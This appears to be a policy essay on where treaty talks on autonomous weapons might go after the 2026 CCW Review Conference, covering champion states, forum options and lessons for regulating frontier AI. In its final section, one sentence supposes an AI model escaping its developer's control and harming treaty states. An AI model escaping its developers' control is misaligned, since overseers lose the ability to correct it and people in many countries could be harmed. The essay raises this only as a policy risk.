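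The CCW also made just enough progress to keep supporters of a treaty there. After the 2023 mandate, delegates had a draft to improve and a 2026 deadline. Governments would probably have left more readily if talks had stopped completely. A state that opposes a treaty therefore has some reason to accept a slightly stronger mandate occasionally.

Carpenter offered other explanations for the delay. The pandemic had kept campaigners and diplomats from meeting informally, the harms were still speculative, and campaigners disagreed about whether to ban all autonomous weapons or only those that target people. By 2026 the pandemic was over and armies were using autonomous functions in combat, but the supporters still chose Geneva. This suggests that their wish to include the major powers mattered more.

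### Champion states and the cost of hosting

Campaign groups cannot convene a treaty conference themselves, so they need a champion state, a government that hosts, funds and leads the process. Canada did this for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions, with help from a core group of other governments. Norway also paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend, and the UN Development Programme helped run the scheme.

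The meetings are fairly cheap. At the rate estimated for the CCW's next talks, 25 days of meetings would cost about $870,000. Travel grants, extra staff and preparatory conferences might make the total several times higher, but a rich country could still easily afford it.

Defying the United States is probably riskier politically now than when Canada and Norway did it. The United States was their most important ally, but neither country feared an invasion then. European governments now rely on American help against Russia, so they have more reason to avoid a dispute with Washington. A host can also gain influence and a reputation for moral leadership, which Carpenter, citing the political scientist Naomi Egel, thinks especially attractive to middle powers.

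Willing states have experienced leaders available, since six of the seven states that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons in October 2026 had helped lead earlier weapons treaty talks. Austria, Ireland and Mexico had each belonged to the core groups for landmines, cluster munitions and the nuclear ban. Belgium had helped lead the landmine talks, New Zealand the cluster munitions talks and Brazil the nuclear ban talks. Panama, the seventh, had not been in any of these groups. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that the compromise with a 2028 deadline came from Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, another country from the cluster munitions group.

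Austria looks like the most obvious host for treaty talks on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons, and 40 states have endorsed the summary of its Vienna conference. By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate from the CCW draft, compared with the 46 that Norway started with on cluster munitions. That is enough to begin talks outside the CCW, but it is less clear how many states would join Austria there.

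A treaty without the larger US allies would also carry less weight. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a nonbinding agreement in November. Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. The list may oversimplify their positions. The same article says European and NATO states were willing to accept a protocol, and in September Germany had asked to keep a ban on manufacture in any future negotiations.

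### The options after November 2026

Several campaigners called for a change of forum as soon as the Review Conference ended. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, urged frustrated governments to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard" (*Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). Løvold wrote that governments serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada, a veteran of the landmine campaign, said there were still paths to a treaty but "they do not lead through the CCW".

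UN officials were more patient. According to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The seven governments' views matter more than hers, because they have to decide whether to wait for the expert group's report in 2028.

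They have four main options. The dates below assume that each process would move as fast as its closest precedent.

| Option | What it requires | Earliest likely adoption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the CCW | Agreement by every party | November 2028 | Russia or the United States can block it |
| Independent talks, starting in early 2027 | A host and a group of committed states | Mid-2028 | Some allies of the United States may stay away |
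| A conference called by the General Assembly in late 2027 | A majority vote for a mandate | Mid-2028 | Opponents can attend and slow the talks, or boycott them |
| A General Assembly vote on a text blocked in the CCW | A complete draft treaty | Late 2028 or early 2029 | Opponents help write the text and can keep it weak or unfinished |

An independent process that started soon could therefore finish before the expert group reports. Bot Mutiny reports that in November Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch adviser who wrote its 2022 call to leave the CCW, dismissed the American proposal for a five-year mandate, arguing that governments can negotiate a treaty in fifteen months. Her estimate fits the precedents, but those talks were about physical weapons with clearer definitions.

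Talks in the General Assembly would include the more than 60 UN members that do not belong to the CCW, some of which resent having no say. On the last day of the Review Conference, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-members from the talks. A large majority in the Assembly also supports negotiations, though the October 2026 resolution asked the CCW to conduct them.

So far, supporters of a treaty have used their majority in the General Assembly cautiously. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School considers the 2025 New York consultations a success for supporters, but the Assembly did not arrange a second round for 2026 because some states objected. Those states had no veto, but supporters apparently preferred a milder resolution that more governments would accept.

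The last option could become more attractive in 2028. The expert group now has to write an instrument, so by then supporters may have a complete text that only a few states reject, much as supporters of the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty did. If they start separate talks in 2027, they might not get that text, because opponents could blame the new process and stop cooperating in Geneva.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also have different effects from the landmine treaty. Clearing a minefield protects people whether or not other countries join, but a government that limits its own autonomous weapons does not make its people safer from a neighbor's. The parties could still refuse to export banned systems, agree on how to test permitted ones and protect civilians from their own forces. Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatize than mines were, because observers often cannot tell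 whether a machine chose the target. The recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that a narrow treaty might last longer, because states near Russia would have less reason to leave it.

### Whether this could work for frontier AI

Frontier AI is a harder case because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese. More than 50 countries had made antipersonnel mines and many more had laid them, so a treaty without the largest powers still addressed much of the problem. A hundred governments could agree to limit the training of advanced AI models without affecting most of the companies that train them. If a model helped someone attack computer networks or escaped its developer's control, it could still harm countries that had signed the treaty.

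Willing states would have some influence through their markets. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, and a treaty could extend similar rules to more countries. Companies might accept one common set of tests to keep access to hundreds of millions of customers. But they could withhold a product from those markets, and market rules do little about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

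A few countries also control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in principle limit sales to buyers that accept safety rules, but both depend on the United States for security and would be unlikely to restrict American companies against US wishes. Taiwan is also not a UN member and can join few treaties.

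The Council of Europe's AI convention shows that weakening a treaty to keep a leading power in the talks may not bring that power in. Negotiators weakened the convention's rules on private companies largely to satisfy the United States, which signed but has not ratified. The negotiators of the landmine treaty refused the exceptions the United States wanted, and it did not sign. The United States is not a party to either treaty, but the landmine negotiators got the stricter text they wanted.

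A smaller treaty could still be useful. Its parties could pool money and experts for testing models, require developers in their territory to report serious incidents, and agree on how to respond when a model causes harm across borders. Britain would be an especially valuable member because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. These measures would not limit the most capable American and Chinese systems.

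Governments could limit a technology through a treaty that takes effect only when both the United States and China ratify it. No other country would have to restrain its companies unless both leading powers were bound too. But either power could keep the treaty out of force indefinitely by not ratifying it, as several states have done with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty since 1996.
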